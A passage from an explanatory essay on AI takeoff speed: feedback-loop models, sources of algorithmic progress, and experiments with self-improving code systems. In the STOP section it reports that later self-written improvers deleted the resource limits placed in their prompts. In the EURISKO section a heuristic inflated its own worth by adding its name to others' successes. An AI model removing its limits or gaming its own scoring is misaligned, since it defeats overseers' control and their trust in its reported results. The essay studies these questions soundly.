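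They think temporary "growth spurts" are very likely, because AI will help with some parts of model development much more than others. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI cuts one of them a hundredfold, to 0.5 units. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so efficiency almost doubles, but improving the same process further can save at most another 0.5 units. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If a piece of low-level code already uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity, no programmer can make it more than twice as fast.

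Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results take few resources to check, such as speeding up the code that runs a finished model. They expect it to help less with new architectures, which take many resources to check. This is close to the sceptics' view that testing limits progress, but it implies that progress would be uneven. An AI might quickly make the improvements it can test in an hour, then slow down when the remaining ones take a month to test.

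A spurt could also accelerate only some abilities. AI might become much better at improving algorithms, and use this to become better still, without improving nearly as fast at tasks whose results are hard to score. Cunningham and colleagues call abilities like improving algorithms narrow, and those that matter to the wider economy broad. Superintelligence would require both, so a self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms, which needs only narrow abilities, might not lead to it. They acknowledge that a narrow system could discover something with much wider uses, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

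The basic model holds the number of chips constant, but companies also earn money from AI and spend it on more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop adds to the others and could produce acceleration even if the research loop alone were too weak to do so. This loop is slower, though, because it requires building chips and data centres.

### How strong the loop is now

To find out whether the condition holds today, Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks. The loop sustains itself if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

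- the returns to research, *r*, which they put at 1, because efficiency and research input each roughly tripled every year;
- the proportional gain in research productivity from one extra ECI point, which nobody has measured directly;
- the effect of efficiency on the ECI, which they put at 6.5, meaning that a model gains about 6.5 points when its training compute rises 2.7-fold, and they assume it gains as much when efficiency rises 2.7-fold.

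The unmeasured quantity, the gain in research productivity per point, therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by more than about 15 percent.

For a rough comparison, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI helped programmers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and note that speeding up people's work raises research output less than proportionally, because research needs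 more than labour.

The gap between 9 and 15 percent is less decisive than it looks, because the threshold depends on *r*. If *r* is 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, the threshold falls to about 8 percent, and the loop would already be strong enough. With the chess estimate of 0.83, the threshold rises to about 19 percent. A better estimate of the productivity gain could also reverse the result for the higher *r*, because if Claude only doubles productivity, the gain is about 4 percent per point, which is below all three thresholds.

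The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year. If AI had made research only 1.2 times as productive after the first eight points, and the rest of the fourfold gain came with the last eight, the recent gain would be about 15 percent per point, almost exactly the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their calculation predates METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic. *Iron Makes Iron*, a blog post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, quotes the study as finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

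The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He credits Cunningham and colleagues' model in his chart of the loop's strength, but their numbers imply a much smaller gap. With a gain of 9 percent per point, the product of the three quantities is about 0.56, so the loop would need to be only about 1.8 times stronger.

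With the other two quantities unchanged, their formula gives a gap of five to ten times only if AI has made research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, instead of four times, over those 16 points. That assumption is pessimistic but not far-fetched, because technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and people tend to overestimate such gains. On these figures, the lower end of Naam's range is easier to defend than the upper end. Naam expects AI to progress very rapidly compared with almost any other technology, and he says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated its progress.

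### What the models take for granted

Advocates and sceptics of a rapid takeoff disagree largely about the returns to intelligence, meaning how much more a better mind can discover. In the models, these returns are an assumption, not a result. The simple growth equation treats an improved AI as equivalent to more copies of the old one, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He suggests treating it as something of a lower bound, because an AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

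An estimate of *r* from past research is a lower bound only if the rest of the model is right. A model that leaves out the chips and time needed for experiments may predict more progress than any number of AI researchers could deliver. Yudkowsky could say that estimates of *r* measure the effect of hiring more people of ordinary human ability, while human evolution shows what happens when minds get better. A sceptic could answer that those researchers also had more chips every year. No estimate of *r* from past research can settle this disagreement, because nobody has yet observed research by minds much better than human ones.

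Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid the problem by directly measuring how better AI affects research. They admit that the returns to intelligence are poorly understood, but they don't need a theory of those returns to find out whether the loop is currently strong enough. Such a measurement applies only to models that companies have already built. Ord shows that nobody can use returns over a limited period to confirm or rule out growth to infinity without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. Growth can be slow at first and much faster later, or the reverse.

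The choice of measure can also mislead. Ord gives the example of METR's time horizon, which could in principle rise to infinity once a model never failed at the kinds of task in METR's collection. That model might still be worse than a person at learning from experience or having original ideas.

All these models also assume that progress is smooth. They can be used to estimate how fast many small advances could add up, but not to decide whether there will be many small advances or one large one. In the growth equation, Bostrom's missing insight could appear only as a jump in *A* that the equation does not explain, and an estimate of *r* from years without such a jump cannot show how likely one is.

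## Where past advances in AI came from

Researchers have started rebuilding old language models and comparing them with new ones to find out whether gains in algorithmic efficiency came from a few ideas or from hundreds. The growth rate of efficiency doesn't show this, or whether anyone could have found those ideas without large experiments.

### Two changes account for most of the gain

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared three designs. The oldest, an LSTM (long short-term memory network), was the standard design for language before 2017. It reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. The newest was a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, which can compare each word directly with the words before it. The middle design was a transformer without four improvements that became common after 2017,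 such as a better way of marking word order. The researchers trained each design at many sizes, the largest with 29 million weights, and recorded how much computing power each needed to predict text equally well.

Most of the individual improvements saved little computing power. When Gundlach and colleagues changed one component of a small transformer at a time, no change cut the computing power needed by as much as half. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them, along with the gain from replacing the LSTM, predicts a 21.7-fold saving, but the actual saving at that size was 7.9-fold. Such overlap would make it harder to reach superintelligence through a long series of small gains. A hundred improvements of 7.15 percent make a thousandfold gain only if they multiply in full. If they overlapped as much as these did, it would take about 150.

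Replacing the LSTM with the transformer was different because the benefit grew with scale. Each tenfold increase in computing power cut the avoidable part of the LSTM's prediction error by about 14 percent, and the transformer's by about 19 percent. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these trends to a typical large training run of 2023, which used about 10²² arithmetic operations. They estimate that switching from the LSTM to an early transformer cut the computing power needed at that scale by a factor of 352.

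The other large gain came from correcting a mistake. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan published a rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more text. Under this rule, a developer with 100 times the computing power would train a model about 29 times larger on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers led by Jordan Hoffmann trained more than 400 models and found that the model and the text should each grow about tenfold. People call this "Chinchilla" scaling, after the model DeepMind built to demonstrate it.

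| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All changes together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply, so every doubling counts equally.

The total is very uncertain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho notes that the study extends its curves about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. If the difference between the two slopes were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total could range from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold, and another version of this check gives a far wider range. The LSTM might also do better if researchers tuned it for as many years as they have tuned the transformer. But the two large changes account for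 most of the gain in all of these sensitivity checks.

### Old ideas that gain value with scale

If an idea's benefit grows with scale, a company can seem to be discovering new ideas when it is only running an old one on more chips. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts to process each word. They imagine a company that adds this feature to its transformers and then trains larger ones every year without changing anything else. Its efficiency appears to rise by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but shows no improvement when measured against ordinary transformers, because its models stay twice as efficient as those.

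People with few chips have therefore gained much less from better algorithms than people with many. For a training run of 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of only about 20-fold between 2012 and 2023, less than the 32-fold improvement they expect from hardware over ten years. Cunningham and colleagues summarise this as about 1.5-fold progress a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, although the latest frontier figure from Gundlach and colleagues is 2.1-fold.

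Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of the results to estimate that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, instead of every 7, if nobody had trained with more than 10¹⁸ operations. Nearly all of that slower progress would still have come from the transformer. Forethought adds that Gundlach and colleagues may understate the effect of scale. They treat mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain, but later studies put it at 7-fold or 20-fold in large runs and find that it keeps growing with scale.

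This is another reason estimates of *r*, the returns to research, may overstate what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed number of chips. They usually credit all growth in efficiency to research effort, but some may have come from larger training runs. But Forethought notes that larger runs may also make new kinds of improvement possible, so an AI that took over research after another large increase in computing power might have many more ideas to find than researchers do now.

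### How fast efficiency has risen

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024). They fitted a statistical model to published results, rather than rebuilding old models, and found that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of nearly threefold a year. Other estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* are similar, including a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

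Later estimates are mostly higher. Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI post is a tenfold efficiency gain each year, including gains from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. He finds this number hard to explain. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their designs are not very different.

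MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a still higher figure, but it measures how quickly the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls after a model first reaches that level. Part of that fall can come from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability and took about 3 percent as much computing power to train. A self-improving AI at the frontier would have no better model to copy, so catch-up rates are weak evidence of how fast it could advance.

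Much of the progress may also have come from better data. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), although he thought algorithms were starting to contribute more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by training combinations of model designs and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest text reduced the computing power needed 12-fold, and the newest design reduced it 3.7-fold. Together, they improved efficiency by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, far less than the 44-fold improvement if the two gains had multiplied.

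| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small training runs, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 1.49–1.65 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Initial training at the frontier, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | very wide |
| Ho and colleagues | Initial training, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold | 1.8–6.3 |
| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | about 10-fold | 2–50 |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models | about 60-fold | none given |

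Patel and Han warn that their result may not hold for the largest models. A small model has little capacity, so the choice of training text matters a great deal, while a large one can tolerate worse text without much harm. They also think better designs mattered mainly because they prevented the failures that occur as training runs grow, which made enormous runs possible. Small-scale comparisons don't measure this benefit.

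The gains from training data seem to fit the sceptics' view that progress takes many tested advances. People collected more of the web, removed duplicates, tried various filters, and kept whatever improved the models trained on the resulting text.

### How researchers found the transformer

Most of the transformer's parts already existed, although it looks like the decisive kind of insight that Bostrom had in mind if it supplied 72 percent of the gain. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), by a team based mostly at Google, introduced the design. In 2014, translation researchers had added a mechanism called attention to recurrent networks, the family that includes the LSTM, so that a network could use the most relevant words of the original sentence. Residual connections, which make deep networks easier to train, came from image recognition in 2015. Layer normalisation,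 which keeps the numbers inside a network within a workable range, followed in 2016. The 2017 paper mainly proposed removing the recurrent part and relying on attention instead.

The team that developed the transformer had good reasons to expect it to work. A recurrent network has to process words in order, but attention can process them all at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. Attention also connects distant words in a single step. The details came from trial and error. According to the credits in "Attention Is All You Need", one team member "designed, implemented, tuned and evaluated countless model variants". In the published tests, translation got worse with only one attention mechanism per layer, and also with too many. The standard version took 12 hours to train on eight graphics chips, so the team could run many trials.

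Dropping the recurrent part was arguably one insight, and it came from reasoning. The finished transformer also drew on several older inventions and many tests. A more intelligent researcher might have put the parts together sooner, but not by much, because layer normalisation appeared only about a year before the transformer. Such a researcher might also have invented the parts earlier, but we can't tell from the history how much time that would have saved.

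"Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, reported results in translation and grammatical analysis, but not in general reasoning. Those tests could not show how much more useful the design would be in a training run many thousands of times larger. The transformer is thus closer to a major discovery that takes years of chip-building to exploit than to one that sets off a takeoff within weeks.

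### Sudden jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* looked for advances that were worth decades of ordinary progress. For each measure, such as the explosive power of a kilogram of material, the researchers worked out the previous rate of improvement and calculated how many years of progress at that rate a single event had delivered. They called an event worth 10 to 100 years a moderate discontinuity and anything above that a large one. If a record had been rising by 5 units a year and one invention raised it by 600, the jump would be worth 120 years.

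Grace (2020) reports 88 discontinuities in 38 trends, drawn from 21 case studies. Each was a sudden jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and 63 separate events produced them. Many were doubtful because the earlier trend was unclear. Only ten events produced jumps that were both worth at least a century of progress and "robust", meaning that they clearly departed from the past trend. Another five events produced robust jumps worth less than a century.

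Large jumps do happen, but this count can't show how likely one is in AI, because the researchers picked cases that already looked like possible jumps. Such jumps are probably much rarer in technology as a whole.

The ten large and robust events also had different origins, so a big jump doesn't imply that someone reasoned their way to it. The ten include the first nuclear weapons and the superconductor yttrium barium copper oxide, which works at far higher temperatures than earlier ones. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think nuclear weapons were possible years before anyone built one, though building them still took experiments on an enormous scale. Researchers found the superconductor in 1987 by trying different compounds, when no theory had predicted it.

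By the same standard, the transformer was a modest jump. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it improved efficiency about 77-fold at the scale of 2017. If efficiency was already rising threefold a year, that equals only about four years of progress. If it was rising 1.5-fold a year, the jump equals nearly 11 years, which barely qualifies as moderate. AI progress is so fast that a discontinuity has to be very large to stand out. At threefold a year, a single event would have to produce a 59,000-fold gain to equal ten years of progress.

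### AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the system. Earlier versions were trained on human games before playing against themselves, but AlphaGo Zero began with the rules and random moves. Given a position, its neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win. A search program used those suggestions to look ahead and usually found better moves. Training then adjusted the network to match the search program's choices and the results of the games. The improved network made the next search better, and the cycle repeated.

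After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version trained for 40 days and played 29 million games. The finished program could play on a single machine with four of Google's specialised chips, but training it took far more computing power. During training it ran 1,600 simulations for every move, so at about 200 moves a game, the three-day run required roughly 1.6 trillion simulations. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) estimated that AlphaGo Zero used about 300,000 times as much computing power as AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012.

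In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky emphasised that the program had become stronger without using anything people had learned about Go over many centuries. Its design was also simpler than its predecessor's. He took this as evidence against Hanson's view that an AI needs a great deal of accumulated content, and for his own view that a good architecture can do without it.

Hanson replied in *What Evidence Is AlphaGo Zero Re AGI Complexity?* (2017) that computer science has long had simple and general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list, but that none has come close to general intelligence. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool but doubted that it was the last one needed.

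Yudkowsky was right about Go, but the later success of language models trained on human writing fits Hanson's view better. AlphaGo Zero's design also combined more ideas than it appears to. DeepMind's tests showed that a newer type of network added about 600 Elo points, and that merging two separate networks into one added about 600 more. Each gain multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 32. The program improved itself through play, but its learning method stayed the same, so it did not get better at improving itself.

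### How much computing power goes to experiments

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that, of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, 10 percent went to final training runs and 90 percent to experiments. They report similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly published models. "Experiments" here means any training that did not directly shape a released model, so the 90 percent could include a failed full-sized run as well as thousands of small tests.

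This is strong evidence that human researchers rely heavily on testing. OpenAI employs some of the best people in the field and has reason to save money, but it still could not choose its designs by argument alone. The 90 percent figure is weaker evidence about a superhuman researcher, because it doesn't show how many of those tests better judgement could make unnecessary. Suppose OpenAI had used 100 units of computing power, 90 of them for experiments. A researcher who needed a tenth as many tests could have produced the same models with 19 units, or used the original 100 to explore far more ideas.

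### Can more researchers replace chips?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether research labour can stand in for experimental compute. Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, like buses and trains. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, like drivers and buses. Whitfill and Wu combine computing power for research, *K*, and labour, *L*, into a single quantity of research effort, *F*:

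*F* = [*γ* × *K*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + (1−*γ*) × *L*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

The weight *γ* sets the relative importance of computing power. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing power, a company uses about *σ* percent more computing power per worker. The inputs are substitutes if *σ* is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

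The difference is enormous if AI suddenly provides a thousand times as much labour and the number of chips stays the same. With equal weights, the formula gives these results:

| *σ* | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 330-fold |
| 1 (a special case of the formula) | about 32-fold |
| 0.5 | just under 2-fold |
| 0 | none |

If *σ* is above 1, research effort can keep growing without more chips, and whether progress accelerates depends on *r*. If *σ* is below 1, a fixed supply of chips limits research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as efficiency rises. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because if it were true, human research alone could have caused an explosion.

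They estimated *σ* from staff numbers, wages and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they used computing power as the input, *σ* was 2.58, which suggests that labour and chips are strong substitutes. When they instead used the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, *σ* was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

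The results conflict because the two prices moved in opposite directions. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, but experiments on the largest models became more expensive because the models grew faster than the price of computing fell. For example, if a calculation costs a tenth as much but a full-sized run needs a hundred times as many, the run costs ten times as much. Over the same period, wages made up a shrinking share of the companies' spending. This suggests that computing can substitute for researchers if the input is computing power, which was getting cheaper, but that researchers can't replace experiments if the input is full-sized experiments, since companies spent a larger share on them even as they became more expensive.

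Neither version is convincing. If raw computing power were the right input, accounting for model size should not have changed the answer, but it changed it completely. The version with experiments, however, depends on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of full-sized experiments constant in their data, even though they want to measure the effect of changing it. The one-third ratio is also hard to reconcile with the 90 percent estimate, unless many of the runs they count as training were experiments.

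The study has only 27 observations, many of them partly guesswork, so it leaves the question open. It does identify the deciding factor, which is how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If they can learn enough, they can get by with the chips they have, but if the important tests have to be nearly full-sized, extra researchers will soon be waiting for chips.

### When small tests mislead

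A small test can favor the wrong design if a design's advantage changes with scale. Gundlach and colleagues fitted one curve to the LSTM's results and another to the transformer's. If those curves held for much smaller models, they would cross at around 10¹³ operations. A researcher testing below that scale would prefer the LSTM and might abandon the transformer, even though the transformer is hundreds of times more efficient in a large run.

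Kaplan's rule for balancing model size and the amount of training text went wrong in a similar way. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of his models. He had left some weights out of his count, and in models that small they made up a large share of the total. His rule and Hoffmann's give similar results at moderate sizes, so the mistake made a large difference only in the biggest runs.

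Other ideas work at small scale but fail at large scale. In the Epoch AI post, Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good in small models but not in large ones. Forethought cites a study which found that removing poor text from training data helps when computing power is scarce, but that with enough computing power it is best not to filter at all.

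Some training methods barely work in small models. For example, companies train reasoning models by letting them attempt problems and rewarding correct answers. If a model tries each problem 64 times and succeeds once in a thousand attempts, only about 6 percent of the problems produce a correct answer to learn from. If it succeeds once in ten attempts, nearly all of them do. Millidge attributes the recent success of this kind of training partly to better data, because models had first become good enough to earn some reward.

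### How a better researcher might need fewer chips

Whitfill and Wu suggest that more research labour could go into choosing and designing experiments. A team that tests ideas at random wastes most of its computing power on bad ones. If better judgement raised the share of successful ideas from one in ten to one in two, each success would take a fifth as much computing power. Even better judgement could at most halve that amount, since a researcher who is always right still has to run one test to confirm each idea, or else trust it untested.

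Tests can also require little computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Patel and Han cite, observed that automated researchers could find many past improvements in data by training models on different text and comparing them. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight older graphics chips. An AI company has many thousands of better chips, so AI researchers could run a huge number of tests that size.

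More efficient algorithms don't by themselves reduce the computing power needed to test ideas at full scale. If a discovery halves the computing power needed for a given result, a company can run twice as many experiments at the old level of ability. But it will probably also use the discovery to train a more capable model with the same amount of computing power. Testing the next idea at full scale would then take as much as the last test did.

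Extrapolation is the most promising of these replies. Researchers can train several small models of different sizes and see whether the benefit grows with scale. Forethought reports that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ operations to 28-fold at 10¹⁷. Someone with modest equipment could have seen from this trend that the transformer was worth scaling up. They could not have predicted the exact gain in a large run with much confidence, but to choose between the two designs they only needed to know which would perform better.

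Whitfill and Wu include extrapolation in their model as a multiplier. If a test at a thousandth of full size is reliable, a company can run a thousand useful tests with the compute needed for one full-sized run. A fixed multiplier would make research faster but would not remove the ceiling if labour and experiments are complements. To keep raising that ceiling without more chips, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at using small models to predict how large ones will perform. They could probably do this for gradual trends in prediction error. It would be much harder for advances like reasoning training, because a model the size of GPT-2 would have earned too few rewards to show any trend.

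## Experiments with AI systems that improve code, including their own

Since the early 1980s, researchers have built programs that change code, test the result and keep what works. Some change their own code, and these come closest to testing self-improvement directly. The strength of the evidence from each program depends on what it could change, how it evaluated the changes and where its gains stopped.

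### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, the program that Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about in 2008, used rules of thumb called heuristics, such as looking at the extreme cases of any concept that has proved useful. Lenat wrote the heuristics in the same format as the concepts they applied to, so a heuristic could change other heuristics or even itself. EURISKO gave each heuristic a numerical worth and spent more time on those it rated higher.

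EURISKO's best-known success came in a science-fiction war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a fixed budget. It simulated battles between its designs and used the results to change both the ships and its own heuristics. Lenat won the American championship with EURISKO's fleet in 1981, and again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules.

It is hard to say how much of this the program achieved by itself. Lenat reviewed its results after about every twelve hours of running time, removing heuristics he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself about 60 percent of the credit and the program 40 percent, and thought neither could have won alone. He did not publish the code, so for decades nobody else could check his account.

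One EURISKO heuristic also earned an undeserved high worth by adding its own name to the list of creators of other successful heuristics. A deeper problem was that EURISKO ran out of changes worth testing. Lenat and John Seely Brown concluded in 1984 that his approach had worked because small changes to short programs in Lisp, the language he used, often produced something meaningful. As the concepts became more complicated, most small changes produced nonsense.

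### An improver that works on itself

Language models can help with that problem because the changes they propose usually make sense. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) started with a short program called an improver. It takes a piece of code and a function that scores the code, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score.

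The improver is also a piece of code, so another function can score it. Its score is the average result it achieves on a set of tasks:

score of *I* = the average over all tasks of *u*(*I*(*u*, *s*, *L*))

Here *I* is the improver, *L* is the language model, *s* is the initial solution to a task, and *u* is the function that scores solutions. Zelikman and colleagues gave the improver its own code and this scoring function, replaced the improver with the code it returned, and repeated this.

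The main task in the experiments used strings of ten bits. Each string has a label that shows whether a hidden selection of its bits contains an odd number of ones, but some labels are wrong. The program has to predict the correct labels of new strings. Average scores on new examples rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement when the language model was GPT-4, but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

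An improver from the fourth round also beat the original on five tasks it had not worked on before. On one of them, a logic problem called 3-SAT, the score rose from 21 to 75 percent, though on another it rose only from 20.6 to 22.1 percent. GPT-4 gave the improver well-known search methods, such as genetic algorithms, and also proposed some techniques that researchers published only after its training data ended. This is modest evidence that a model can reach new ideas by recombining what it knows, although the system still had to test each idea to see whether it helped.

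The contrast between the models shows only that GPT-4's edits helped more often than they did harm. It does not establish that there is a threshold for self-improvement or that each round made the next one more productive. Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver can get better at other tasks without getting better at improving itself. They also ran too few rounds to find out where the gains would stop. Like EURISKO, the system sometimes cheated. When the researchers wrote resource limits into the improver's prompt, later versions deleted them.

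### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Gödel machine needs a proof before it changes itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system is a coding agent, a language model inside a scaffold that lets it read, write and run code. It can rewrite any part of the scaffold, but not the model's weights. The process goes like this:

1. The system starts with a simple agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files.
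2. It picks an agent from an archive, which at first contains only this one.
3. Another language model reads the records of tasks the agent failed and suggests one general improvement.
4. The agent adds the improvement to its own code, which produces a new agent.
5. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score, even if it scored worse than its parent.

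Keeping weak agents matters because some of them lead to better ones. The system picks parents at random, with these weights:

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (*α* − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + *n*)

In this formula, *α* is the share of tasks the agent solved and *n* is the number of working agents it has already produced. An agent that solved half its tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5, while one that solved 20 percent and has no offspring gets about 0.05. Once the better agent has produced nine working offspring, its weight also falls to 0.05, so the system is about equally likely to choose either one.

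The researchers ran 80 rounds on each of two sets of programming tasks: SWE-bench, made up of real bugs from public software projects, and Polyglot, made up of exercises in several programming languages. They also ran versions of the system with parts removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Agent at the start | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
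| Always changes the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30% |
| No archive, always changes the newest agent | 23% | 14% |

The Polyglot figures come from 50 tasks. The best agent's score fell from 38 percent on those tasks to 30.7 percent on the whole collection, where the starting agent scored 14.2 percent. Some drop is normal when researchers choose the best of many agents on a small test, since luck usually raises the winner's score a little.

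The third row is the most informative about recursion because the original agent made every change. The SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, and letting better agents make the changes added another 11, so most of the full system's gain did not depend on the system getting better at improving itself. A more direct sign that it did get better at this is that 51 percent of new agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent when the original agent made every change.

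A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The agents found many useful changes, none of them dramatic. They learned to view selected lines instead of whole files, to replace a single passage instead of rewriting everything, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The best agent matched OpenHands, a human-designed scaffold for the same model, which solved 51 percent of the same tasks. The researchers do not know whether a longer run would have improved the agents further.

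When Zhang, Hu and colleagues put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into the finished scaffold, the score rose from 50 to 59.5 percent without further edits. That model solved only 19 percent of the tasks with the original scaffold, so both the scaffold and the weights mattered. The scaffold they developed on Polyglot carried over less well, raising the scores of two other models by only about one point each.

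The design assumes that agents that are better at programming tasks are also better at modifying themselves. But the best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents, so an agent's score doesn't reliably predict how well its descendants will do. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor that Ren and colleagues describe, therefore chooses agents by estimating how productive their descendants will be as a group. Another successor, Live-SWE-agent, rewrites its tools while working on a task.

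The Darwin Gödel Machine also could not change its own search process, including the archive and the rule for picking parents. A later system, Hyperagents, makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), this has brought gains in more than one field. Hyperagents comes closer to full recursion than the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it still judges each change by testing it.

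### AlphaEvolve and the size of the next gain

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues presented in 2025, works on other programs instead of its own scaffold. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for more changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969.

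AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of the language models it runs on. It made an important kernel, a piece of low-level code for Google's AI chips, 23 percent faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5 percent of training time, so no speedup of the kernel could have saved more than that.

This 1 percent gain could start runaway improvement only if each gain led to a larger one in the next round. The rough figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply a loop strength of 0.56, meaning that each gain leads to another 0.56 times as large. At that strength, the 1 percent gain would lead to further gains of 0.56 percent, 0.31 percent, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 percent including the original 1 percent.

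AlphaEvolve's results show that an AI system can help speed up the training of the model underlying it, but not that this loop sustains itself. The faster kernel cut training time by 1 percent, which does not in itself make the model more capable. To show that the loop sustains itself, DeepMind would have to find that a model trained with the faster kernel was improved enough to find even larger savings.

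### Agents that speed up training

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a small system called autoresearch. An AI agent changes the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, checks whether the result improved, keeps or discards the change, and starts again (Karpathy, 2026). The person in charge edits only the agent's written instructions.

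VentureBeat reports that the agent ran 126 experiments in one night and reduced the model's prediction error by about 3 percent, from 0.9979 to 0.9697. Karpathy then let it run for two days. According to Fortune (2026), it tried about 700 changes and found 20 that helped, and the same 20 made a larger model train 11 percent faster.

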